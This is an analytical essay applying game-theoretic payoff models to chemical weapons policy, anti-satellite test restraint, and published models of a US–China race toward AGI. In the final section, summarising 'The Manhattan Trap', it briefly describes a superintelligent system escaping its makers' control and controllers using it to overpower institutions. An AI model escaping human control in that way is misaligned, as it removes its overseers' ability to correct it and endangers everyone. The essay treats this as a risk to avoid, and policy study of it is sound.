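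Whether the United States made new chemical weapons depended on who sat in Congress and how hard the president lobbied them, so a payoff table that treats the country as a single player cannot explain this history. The United States went eighteen years without making any, even though it believed the Soviet programme was growing, which it would not have done if it had needed new weapons to match the Soviet Union. Soviet policy also did not change between June 1983, when the House voted no, and July, when the Senate voted yes.

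Production is therefore best described as a two-level game. Supporters of the new weapons ranked the outcomes roughly as in a prisoner's dilemma, with a Soviet lead as the worst. Opponents thought the United States could safely refrain even if Moscow did not (S > P), partly because it still had an old stockpile of about 28,000 tonnes to deter an attack. A country with no stockpile might have been far less willing to stop production. The Soviet Union kept producing for most of the period despite the American halt, which fits a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock and is no evidence that American restraint alone would end the race.

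### How Moscow came to accept inspections

In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty that would let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987), many analysts had thought the United States made the demand to prevent any agreement, and the Soviet acceptance forced it to decide whether it could accept its own proposal. In 1991 the United States helped propose weaker terms that gave the inspected country more control over what inspectors could see.

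Moscow also gave up some secrecy. In October 1987 it showed foreign experts around its previously secret chemical weapons site at Shikhany, and in November Soviet visitors toured an American site at Tooele, Utah, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. In December the Soviet government declared the size of its stockpile.

Binary weapons were probably not the main reason Moscow accepted inspections, because Mikhail Gorbachev was also opening other Soviet military sites to inspectors at the time, as in the INF Treaty on missiles. Supporters of the weapons could still say that pressure had worked. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because Moscow agreed after Congress had approved American production but before production began.

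On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and to cut each country's stocks to 5,000 tons. It never formally took effect, but it ended the binary programme. In July Defense Secretary Dick Cheney prepared to halt work on an artillery shell, a rocket warhead and the Bigeye bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. That September GAO, the congressional auditing office, reported that the Pentagon still wanted to keep the shell production lines on standby.

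### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check the declarations and observe the destruction.

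The inspectors also visit civilian factories, because many ordinary products share ingredients with weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1, which has the strictest limits, covers weapons agents and chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers riskier chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. So far no member has asked for one.

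The main American chemical trade association helped negotiators design the inspections and lobbied for ratification, even though the treaty would let foreign inspectors into its members' plants. The treaty protects business secrets and restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join.

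The Senate was still hard to persuade. Its committees held 13 hearings, and supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure of winning, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Congressional Record shows that senators heard in April 1997 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and their former chairman, Colin Powell, supported the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it came into force. The Joint Chiefs had opposed disarmament with Moscow in 1955. By the 1990s they had less reason to value chemical weapons, and the treaty would restrict countries that might use them against American troops.

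On stockpiles, the 1990 agreement fits an assurance game. Each side would give up most of its weapons if it could see the other doing the same, but would keep 5,000 tons in case the other cheated. American preferences then moved towards harmony. In May 1991 Bush announced that once the convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, even in retaliation, and would destroy its whole stockpile. A government that has given up retaliation doesn't need a stockpile to match its rival's. Verification still mattered because it helped persuade the Senate and made it easier for other countries to disarm.

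Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had almost 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States had almost 28,000 tonnes and destroyed its last chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which eliminated the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Both countries had missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012. The United States was late partly because people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators and got a slower method used instead.

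### Syria, Novichok and compliance in 2026

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Price thought in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the episode was strengthening the taboo, since both sides in the civil war denied using gas and Syria had joined the convention.

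This proved too hopeful about Syria. International investigators later held Bashar al-Assad's forces responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018. Like Iran in the 1980s, the victims could not retaliate with chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors back in, and the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been part of his programme. Syria had declared far fewer, so inspectors had spent years checking an incomplete list.

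There is strong evidence that Russia has broken the treaty, though it denies this. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. That July, Novichok from a discarded bottle killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack on the Skripals, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised it. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. In August 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

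A few grams of nerve gas are enough for an assassination, and no inspection system is likely to find them. A victim's government also gains nothing by keeping its own nerve gas for retaliation. Russia therefore seems to prefer cheating with small secret stocks whatever others do (T > R), even though it destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of battlefield weapons under inspection.

Chemicals are being used on the battlefield again in Ukraine. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian front. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands have accused Russian troops of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks.

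As of 2026, nearly every country belongs to the convention, though Egypt and North Korea have never joined and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Members can vote to condemn a violator, and since 2023 they have declined to re-elect Russia to the executive council. But the OPCW cannot force a member to comply.

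## Anti-satellite weapons: restraint on testing without a treaty

Chemical weapons have a treaty and inspectors, but no treaty forbids a country from blowing up its own satellites to test a weapon. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Russia have all done so, though rarely. Between 1987 and 2006 there was only one suspected case, even though both superpowers had built weapons that could do it.

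An anti-satellite weapon is any device meant to disable or destroy a satellite. The Space Review's *Through a glass, darkly* divides those that fly into space into two kinds. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a passing satellite. A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first, then closes in on its target. A country can also jam a satellite's radio signals or dazzle its cameras with a laser, and neither method leaves debris.

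### Debris as a shared cost

A satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometres a second, so a fragment a few centimetres across can wreck it, but ground radars mostly track pieces larger than 10 centimetres. If a collision happens low enough, thin air drags the debris down within a few years. At 800 kilometres or more, it can stay up for decades, and nobody has a way to clear it. The debris threatens every satellite that crosses its path, including those of the country that made it.

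The figures in this table come from Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), an annual survey by a private American foundation.

| Date | Country | Height | Pieces tracked | Still in orbit in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1982 | Soviet Union (eight tests) | 230–1,000 km | 852 | 334 |
| September 1985 | United States | 555 km | 285 | 0 |
| January 2007 | China | 880 km | 3,533 | 2,535 |
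| February 2008 | United States | 240 km | 175 | 0 |
| March 2019 | India | 300 km | 130 | 0 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 470 km | 1,807 | 12 |

Three smaller incidents, in 1986, 1994 and 2019, produced a total of 69 pieces. China's one test produced about half of all the tracked debris and 87% of the debris that was still in orbit.

Whether a country tests depends on how this shared harm compares with the value of a test. Suppose a successful test is worth b to the country that carries it out, and the debris from any test, its own or its rival's, does it harm worth c. The country gets R = 0 if both refrain, T = b − c if it alone tests, S = −c if only its rival tests, and P = b − 2c if both test. Testing therefore changes its payoff by b − c, whatever its rival does. If c is larger than b, the country has the payoffs of harmony and refrains. If b lies between c and 2c, it has those of a prisoner's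 dilemma, and if b is more than 2c, those of deadlock. With b = 3, a country that loses 5 from each test will refrain. One that loses 2 will test but would prefer a ban, and one that loses only 1 would rather have both countries test.

The United States has the largest c because, according to RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026), it has by far the most satellites and depends on them most. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing for American officials, argues that if the United States regularly created debris and its rivals did the same, the United States would suffer most.

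The calculation produces neither an assurance game nor chicken. For an assurance game, a rival's test would have to make a country's own test more valuable, perhaps because the country would otherwise look weak. For chicken, the second test would have to do much more damage than the first.

### The Soviet moratorium and the American ban

The United States had a working anti-satellite system from 1964 to 1975. Its missiles, based on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, carried nuclear warheads because their guidance was too poor for a direct hit. The Soviet Union built a co-orbital weapon that circled the Earth once or twice, approached its target and exploded, spraying it with shrapnel. *Unmanned Space Programs Activities* counts 20 tests of this weapon between 1968 and the end of 1983. The last took place in June 1982.

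In 1978 President Carter offered Moscow a moratorium. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a 1983 opinion piece, says the Soviets did not respond and kept testing. That account is a little unfair, since the two governments held talks in 1978 and 1979, and Secure World Foundation lists no Soviet test that left debris between May 1978 and April 1980. The talks produced no agreement, and Soviet tests resumed.

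Washington had meanwhile begun work on a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. It was a much better weapon than the Soviet one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012), the Soviet interceptor had to wait an average of six hours for its target's orbit to pass over the launch site, while an F-15 could fly to a suitable place and attack quickly. In August 1983, with the first American flight tests approaching, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced a moratorium that would last as long as other countries, including the United States, refrained from stationing anti-satellite weapons in space.

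Pike (1983), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, urged Washington to accept. He wanted to stop both programmes before the United States had tested its missile, which was so small that a later ban on it might be impossible to verify. The House of Representatives voted on 23 May 1984 to prohibit tests in space, as the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* reported, but the American programme continued. The Air Force fired the missile twice that year without aiming at a satellite. On 13 September 1985 it destroyed Solwind, an ageing American research satellite.

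That December the Air Force put two target satellites into orbit for its next tests. The following day Congress banned tests of the missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. It renewed the ban in 1986. In a May report to Congress, Reagan (1987) said he was "personally committed to developing an operational U.S. ASAT" and asked that the ban not continue. But in November the White House and Congress agreed to extend it, again with an exception if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Congress let the ban lapse in 1988 but refused $100 million for a new ground-based weapon. The administration shelved the F-15 missile the same year. The Air Force had planned to deploy 112, but the manufacturer had built only 15, and flight tests had used five.

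### From the Chinese test to the American pledge

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed FengYun-1C, one of its old weather satellites, with a ground-launched missile. Thirteen months later the US Navy shot down USA-193, a failed American spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth. The US government said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from hurting anyone. The Navy hit the satellite with a missile defence interceptor at a height of about 240 kilometres, low enough that all the tracked debris fell out of orbit within 20 months.

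India destroyed one of its own satellites on 27 March 2019, also at a low altitude. The Secure World Foundation thinks the weapon would be of limited use in a war and is more useful as a bargaining chip or as a way to show that India is keeping pace with China.

On 15 November 2021 a Russian Nudol missile hit Cosmos 1408, a defunct 1,750-kilogram Soviet intelligence satellite. It was Russia's first direct-ascent hit on an object in orbit, according to Project Ploughshares' *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance*. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. Arms Control Association's *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris* quotes Secure World Foundation calling on the United States, Russia, China and India each to stop such tests.

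Of the countries that had tested anti-satellite missiles, only the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" tests of them. It made the promise on 18 April 2022 and said it wanted this to become an international norm. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball 2022) links the announcement to the Russian test five months earlier. By October, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had made the same promise. *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* (Data Center Dynamics) notes that none of those six had ever shown that it had such a weapon. By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States.

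In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries to make the commitment. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* lists Russia and China among the nine against. India abstained. Since 2008 Russia and China have promoted their own treaty, which would ban weapons stationed in orbit but would not cover their ground-launched missiles. As with the disarmament plans of 1955, each side has proposed the limit that would require it to give up the least.

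### Whether restraint was reciprocal

Anti-satellite testing in the 1980s looks at first like an assurance game. The Soviet Union stopped testing, Congress made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, and the American missile launched from an F-15 hit only one satellite.

Reagan's preferences do not fit this reading. He wanted the weapon partly to match the Soviet one, but also to destroy the Soviet satellites that located American ships, aircraft and troops for attack. A Soviet moratorium did not affect those satellites, so he had a reason to arm even if he was sure Moscow would refrain (T > R).

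The Soviet Union doesn't fit an assurance game well either, since an assurance player would have been tempted to resume testing after the American tests. In April 1986 it threatened to end its moratorium if the United States tested its missile against a target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. But it had already kept the moratorium after the Americans destroyed Solwind. It kept it again after September 1986, when the United States destroyed a rocket stage in orbit during a missile defence experiment, which the ban on the F-15 missile did not cover.

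Moscow had a simpler reason to hold back. It had been testing its weapon since the 1960s and would have learned little from another test, while any test would have released the US Air Force from the congressional ban. Moscow also kept developing weapons, and modified at least six MiG-31 fighters to launch an anti-satellite missile. A former test pilot said that in several trials the missile was deliberately aimed to miss its target, to hide the programme from the Americans. If he was right, Moscow was improving its ability to destroy satellites while keeping its promise not to destroy any. His story is unconfirmed, however, and the Union of Concerned Scientists saw no evidence that the Soviets pursued the project seriously.

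Congress came closest to behaving like a player in an assurance game, who arms mainly out of fear. In the late 1980s, reports of a powerful Soviet laser at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan strengthened the case for American weapons. In July 1989 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for a US delegation to visit the site, where it found low-powered lasers that had trouble even tracking satellites. The visit removed much of the fear, and Congress then banned tests of an American military laser against objects in space from 1991 to 1995.

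### How much Congress explains

The laser ban lapsed in 1996, and the following year the Pentagon aimed the laser at a satellite. The Republicans had taken control of Congress in the meantime, while Russia had not become more threatening. This supports a domestic explanation, in which the American side was a two-level game and the majority in Congress decided the outcome. That explanation also fits 1985 to 1988 well, when the president and the Air Force wanted to test and the targets were already in orbit, but a law stopped them. Soviet restraint helped by giving opponents of testing in Congress a good argument.

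After 1988 no law prevented the United States from hitting satellites with missiles, but it did not do so until 2008. In the 1990s Congress was sometimes keener on anti-satellite weapons than the armed forces were. The Pentagon cancelled an Army anti-satellite missile in 1993, and Congress revived it in 1996 with $30 million the Pentagon had not requested. Air Force officers, whose service operated most of the military satellites, said openly that the debris could damage friendly satellites and that the weapon was not worth the risk. In effect, they judged c to be larger than b, which makes restraint the best choice whatever Russia does.

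So Congress accounts for the first three years of American restraint. Harmony better explains the next two decades, partly because the collapse of the Soviet Union left few foreign satellites that the United States urgently wanted to destroy.

### Whether mutual debris was the worst outcome

The United States destroyed a satellite just over 13 months after China's test in 2007, although it chose a height from which the debris would soon fall. India and Russia also tested when thousands of Chinese fragments were already in orbit. This does not fit a game of chicken, in which a country that was sure its rival would carry out a destructive test, or had just seen it do so, would hold back to avoid making things worse.

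Debris could turn testing into a game of chicken. It can hit satellites and create more debris, and with enough of it, collisions might continue without further tests. A country that believed low orbit was close to that point would expect a second test to do far more damage than the first. But none of the four countries has acted as if one more test would be a disaster, and three of the last four tests were low enough that very little debris stayed in orbit for long.

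The game of Chicken better describes the use of these weapons in war. In a 2024 paper quoted by Secure World Foundation, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, warned that a full-scale destructive conflict in space would endanger the satellites on which American forces depend. Both sides would be worse off than if one had backed down, but the side with fewer satellites would lose less, so it takes less risk in threatening such a conflict.

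### When one success is enough

Alternatively, a country may want to show once that it can destroy a satellite, and then have little reason to repeat the test. In the calculation above, b would be large before the first success and small afterwards. China, India and Russia have each hit a satellite with a direct-ascent weapon only once. All three are still developing anti-satellite weapons, so they haven't lost interest in them.

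The Cold War record fits this idea less well. The Soviet Union carried out eight tests that left debris because it was still trying to improve an awkward weapon, and the US Air Force planned several more tests after its success in 1985. The 2008 shot used a different weapon, the Navy's interceptor, which had never hit a satellite before. It is therefore more accurate to say that militaries want to test a new weapon, and that their interest in testing fades once it works.

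India may also have wanted to test before a treaty banned testing. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 had recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had already exploded a nuclear device, and some Indian analysts feared that a ban on anti-satellite tests would likewise favour countries that had already tested. If so, talk of a future ban can encourage a country to test before the ban arrives.

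On this reading, the American pledge is also weaker evidence of cooperation. The United States had already hit satellites with two different missiles and had no evident need to do it again, and nearly all the countries that joined the pledge had nothing to test. The pledge could still influence a country considering its first test, because testing would now mean breaking with 38 governments instead of following an accepted practice.

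### Why Russia tested in 2021

Russia is the hardest case for any account in which concern about debris explains restraint. Its test endangered two of its own cosmonauts, though it could have tested the missile without hitting a satellite. By Secure World Foundation's count, the missile, Nudol, had flown about ten times since 2014, including two successful flights in 2020 that hit nothing.

The Space Review reports that some observers saw the test as a warning to the United States and its NATO allies not to interfere with the coming invasion of Ukraine. The timing fits, since Russian troops crossed the border 14 weeks later. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says that Russia wants weapons that exploit the American military's dependence on satellites, and hitting a real satellite makes such a threat more believable than flying a missile through empty space. But no Russian document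 on the decision has become public, and the development contract dated from 2009, long before anyone was planning this invasion.

The technical explanation is that Russia had not yet demonstrated a direct-ascent hit, as the other three countries had, and after seven years of flights an interception was the obvious next step, even without a war. Both motives could have applied, and each would have raised b at a time when Russia's c was much smaller than America's because Russia had far fewer satellites to lose.

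Russian officials also seem to have put a low value on c. The foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat to space activity, and the defence minister praised the weapon's precision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests gain a country little. That may be right, but a government that believed it would not have chosen a heavy satellite at 470 kilometres as its target. In 2021 Russia preferred testing alone to mutual restraint (T > R), which rules out an assurance game for this decision. This one test cannot show whether Russia would have accepted a ban that bound everyone.

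### What the pledge leaves out

The American pledge covers only one kind of test. A country that makes this pledge may still develop and deploy anti-satellite missiles, fire them at empty points in space, and use them in a war. It may also test co-orbital weapons, lasers and jammers.

The narrow wording makes the pledge easy to check. Several countries can detect a new cloud of debris within hours, so no country needs to admit inspectors. The secret Soviet biological programme, by contrast, ran for 17 years before a defector revealed it.

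A ban on the weapons would be much harder, mainly because missile defence interceptors can also hit satellites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) calls missile defence a key obstacle to formal limits. Satellites are in some ways easier targets than warheads, since they follow predictable orbits and an attacker can choose when to strike. Although the United States has given up one kind of test, it keeps a large potential anti-satellite arsenal. It has 44 ground-based interceptors that could reach a height of roughly 6,000 kilometres, and its newest ship-based type could hit most satellites in low orbit. The Navy needed only a software change to prepare three interceptors for the 2008 shot, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed others.

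Missiles of this kind are also becoming less useful. Networks such as SpaceX's Starlink have thousands of small satellites, so destroying one achieves very little. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many at once. It would destroy satellites nearby, and the radiation it left behind would damage many more over the following weeks, whoever owned them.

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon, and American officials later said it would carry a nuclear device. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the American account is correct, the weapon would suit a player in a game of chicken that expects a disaster in orbit to hurt it less than its rival. The 2022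 pledge would not apply to the weapon, because it is not a direct-ascent missile.

There were no known missile tests against satellites in the year to April 2025, according to an annual threat assessment that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers events through February 2026, found that 13 countries were developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, but that armies were using only non-destructive methods in war, chiefly jamming. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), and there are reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. The US Space Force is hurrying to deploy weapons that match those of its two rivals, The Washington Times (2026) reported in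 February.

As of late 2026, no treaty bans destructive tests, and there is no sign that Russia, China or India has joined the pledge. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space began four years of talks in April 2025 and has until 2028 to propose something broader.

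## Frontier AI: which game the published models give

The governments in the earlier cases left records of what they built and gave up. The competition over frontier AI is still going on, so much of the argument about it relies on formal models. In most of these models, two players, usually the United States and China, decide whether to race towards AGI (AI that matches people at most economically and militarily relevant tasks) or ASI (AI far beyond people at nearly all tasks).

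The models are more alike than their titles suggest. In most of them, a state that is sure its rival will race does best to race too (P > S). They differ on whether a state would race or hold back if it were sure its rival would hold back (T against R), which depends mainly on how much harm a hurried and badly controlled system would do.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the teams skimp on them. The danger grows if the teams are hostile to one another or know too much about one another's progress. But the model does not explain why the teams invest in the race at all, so it cannot show whether they would rather stop.

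### RAND's one-shot model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, took up that question at RAND, where Dresher and Flood had run the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. Their two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risks. One of the two will build AGI first whatever they choose, so refraining here means working at the normal pace, not stopping. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

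- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still use the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than 1/2.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

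| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerated** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the gain from speed, g, which is the improvement in a country's chance of finishing first multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If g > c, a country accelerates even when it is sure that its rival won't, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

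If g < c, a country that is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too. But a rival that accelerates has already imposed the shared cost c, so P − S equals g, and the country does better to accelerate as well. This is the assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so g = 0.2 × 80 = 16. With c = 10, the payoffs are T = 66, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 34, a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 30, they are R = 60, T = 46, P = 30 and S = 14, an assurance game.

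Under the formula for assurance games, a country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least g/c. That threshold is 53% when c = 30, 10% when c = 160, and 94% when c = 17, barely past the border with the prisoner's dilemma. Crossing the border therefore changes very little at first, because restraint becomes possible only between countries that are each almost certain that the other will hold back.

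Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the four quantities. Despite its title, their paper shows when AGI would be a prisoner's dilemma but does not show that it is one. It also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which leaves out the misperceptions that mattered so much in the 1980s.

### When AGI ends the game

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of later retaliation can keep both sides cooperating. The arrival of AGI would end the game, so there might be no later round in which to retaliate. RAND's second model is therefore played in rounds, and AGI has a fixed probability, h, of arriving in each one. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from the AI they already have.

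In the simpler version, each country picks a pace at the start and keeps it. The expected number of rounds that pass without AGI is N = (1 − h)/h. Let i be the extra amount that a country earns per round by accelerating alone, compared with what it earns when both keep the baseline pace. Mutual restraint is then stable if

c > g + iN.

With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, N is 9. If fast development earns 2 more per round, c has to exceed 16 + 18 = 34, so even the assurance game above (c = 30) becomes a temptation to race. If careful development earns 1 more per round, c only has to exceed 7. Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is true only if careful development earns more per round. If it earns less, a longer wait increases the total gain from racing.

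In the other version, the countries can react to each other. Both keep the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable when c > hg. The country that accelerates first has a better chance of winning for only one round before its rival catches up, but both countries then bear the risks of a hurried race until AGI arrives. With c = 10 and g = 16, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game, restraint is now stable if h is below 62.5%.

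A round is the time a country takes to notice that the other has sped up and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month. If noticing and responding takes a month, h is 10% and retaliation is a strong threat. If it takes a year, h is 72% and a country does better by cheating. Faster detection can make restraint sustainable even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is not so close that a country speeding up would probably reach it before being detected.

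*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs a model by Domingos and Han that puts the risk on the winner instead of on everyone. In any single round, the unsafe choice brings more progress whatever the opponent does, but a winner who has often chosen it is more likely to suffer a setback. Successful strategies spread through a population of players, and here too the level of risk determines whether restraint can last. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to be unsafe always. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is tit for tat.

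### What a second racer adds

RAND's model treats one reckless country as exactly as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues mention that changing this would change the game, but they leave the change to future work. The following version is therefore not theirs. Let the shared cost be c1 if one country accelerates and c2 if both do, and leave everything else as it was. Then two comparisons matter:

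- Accelerating against a country that holds back pays if g > c1.
- Holding back against a country that accelerates pays if c2 − c1 > g.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 as before (g = 16), four pairs of costs give four different games.

| c1 | c2 | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 35 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 25 | Assurance |
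| 10 | 40 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 20 | Chicken |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 0 | Harmony |

A single c makes c2 − c1 equal to zero, which rules out chicken and harmony as long as first place is worth more than second and speed helps a country finish first. RAND's appendix discusses both games but dismisses them as unrealistic because they would need strange assumptions, such as caution improving a country's chance of finishing first. With two costs, neither game needs such assumptions.

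Whether c2 is much larger than c1 depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose only the safety of the winning system matters. If both countries accelerate, the winner has certainly cut corners. If only one does, the probability that the winner has cut corners is 1 − x, here 70%, so c1 is 70% of c2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c2 is below about 23, an assurance game if it is between about 23 and 53, and harmony above that. Chicken can't occur because x is less than 1/2.

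An AI race is a game of chicken only if the rivalry itself is dangerous. A lone racer with a comfortable lead might still take reasonable care, whereas two close rivals might abandon their precautions or go to war. Attacks on a rival's programme can also create a game of chicken, though more because of escalation than because of AI.

Harmony can also arise if coming second is better. If B is larger than A, perhaps because the follower can copy the leader's work cheaply and avoid its mistakes, g is negative and no country wants to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues consider a second-mover advantage plausible but leave it out of their model.

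### The case that racing defeats itself

Late in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. In reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the race for AGI and argues that they make the race a mistake.

The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. It also assumes that states are rational and well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

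The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The racer could avoid this if the rival had not understood what ASI meant, but then there would be no race to win. The racer could try to keep the project secret, which would be very hard. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

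The second danger is that the system escapes its makers' control, which would be catastrophic if it could defeat every army. Such a system would also need to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of its competitors, leaving little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is the concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign ones, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

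They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if they expected others to. Their illustrative payoffs for this trust dilemma are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table has to be read with the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. This supports their view that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

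But the 11% depends on S being only slightly below P, which fits poorly with their other assumptions. For a state that cares most about survival, being at a rival's mercy is as bad as any other outcome. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which means more than 90% confidence in Chinese restraint rather than 11%.

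Katzke and Futerman use the example to concede that a self-interested state may risk everyone's survival. They answer that each side can see that the other has no reason to cheat, so even modest verification would start to build trust. That is reasonable if both sides rank the outcomes this way and each knows that the other does. The American and Soviet governments of the 1980s may have had such preferences for years without either believing that the other did.

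*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in steps. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma that racers have in mind, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. It then lowers P to 1 because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely and would give safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. Arming is still dominant. The game changes at the next step, which lowers T to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. It might also steal the leading model, copy it by training on its outputs, or sabotage it.

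T and R are now equal, so racing is no longer dominant. But a state would have to be certain that its rival will hold back before restraint was as good as racing. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they put the game on the border with the prisoner's dilemma, where trust is hardest to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so.

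They also leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Including it could lower P below S and turn the game into chicken, but only if a second racer added a lot to the danger.

Both sides of this debate cite Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025). Abraham and colleagues group it with these two papers as a study of when cooperation is desirable and stable. *Multipolar Trap*, an online research report, quotes Young's warning that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma without intervention. These readings are compatible because Young finds conditions under which cooperation lasts but thinks someone has to bring them about.

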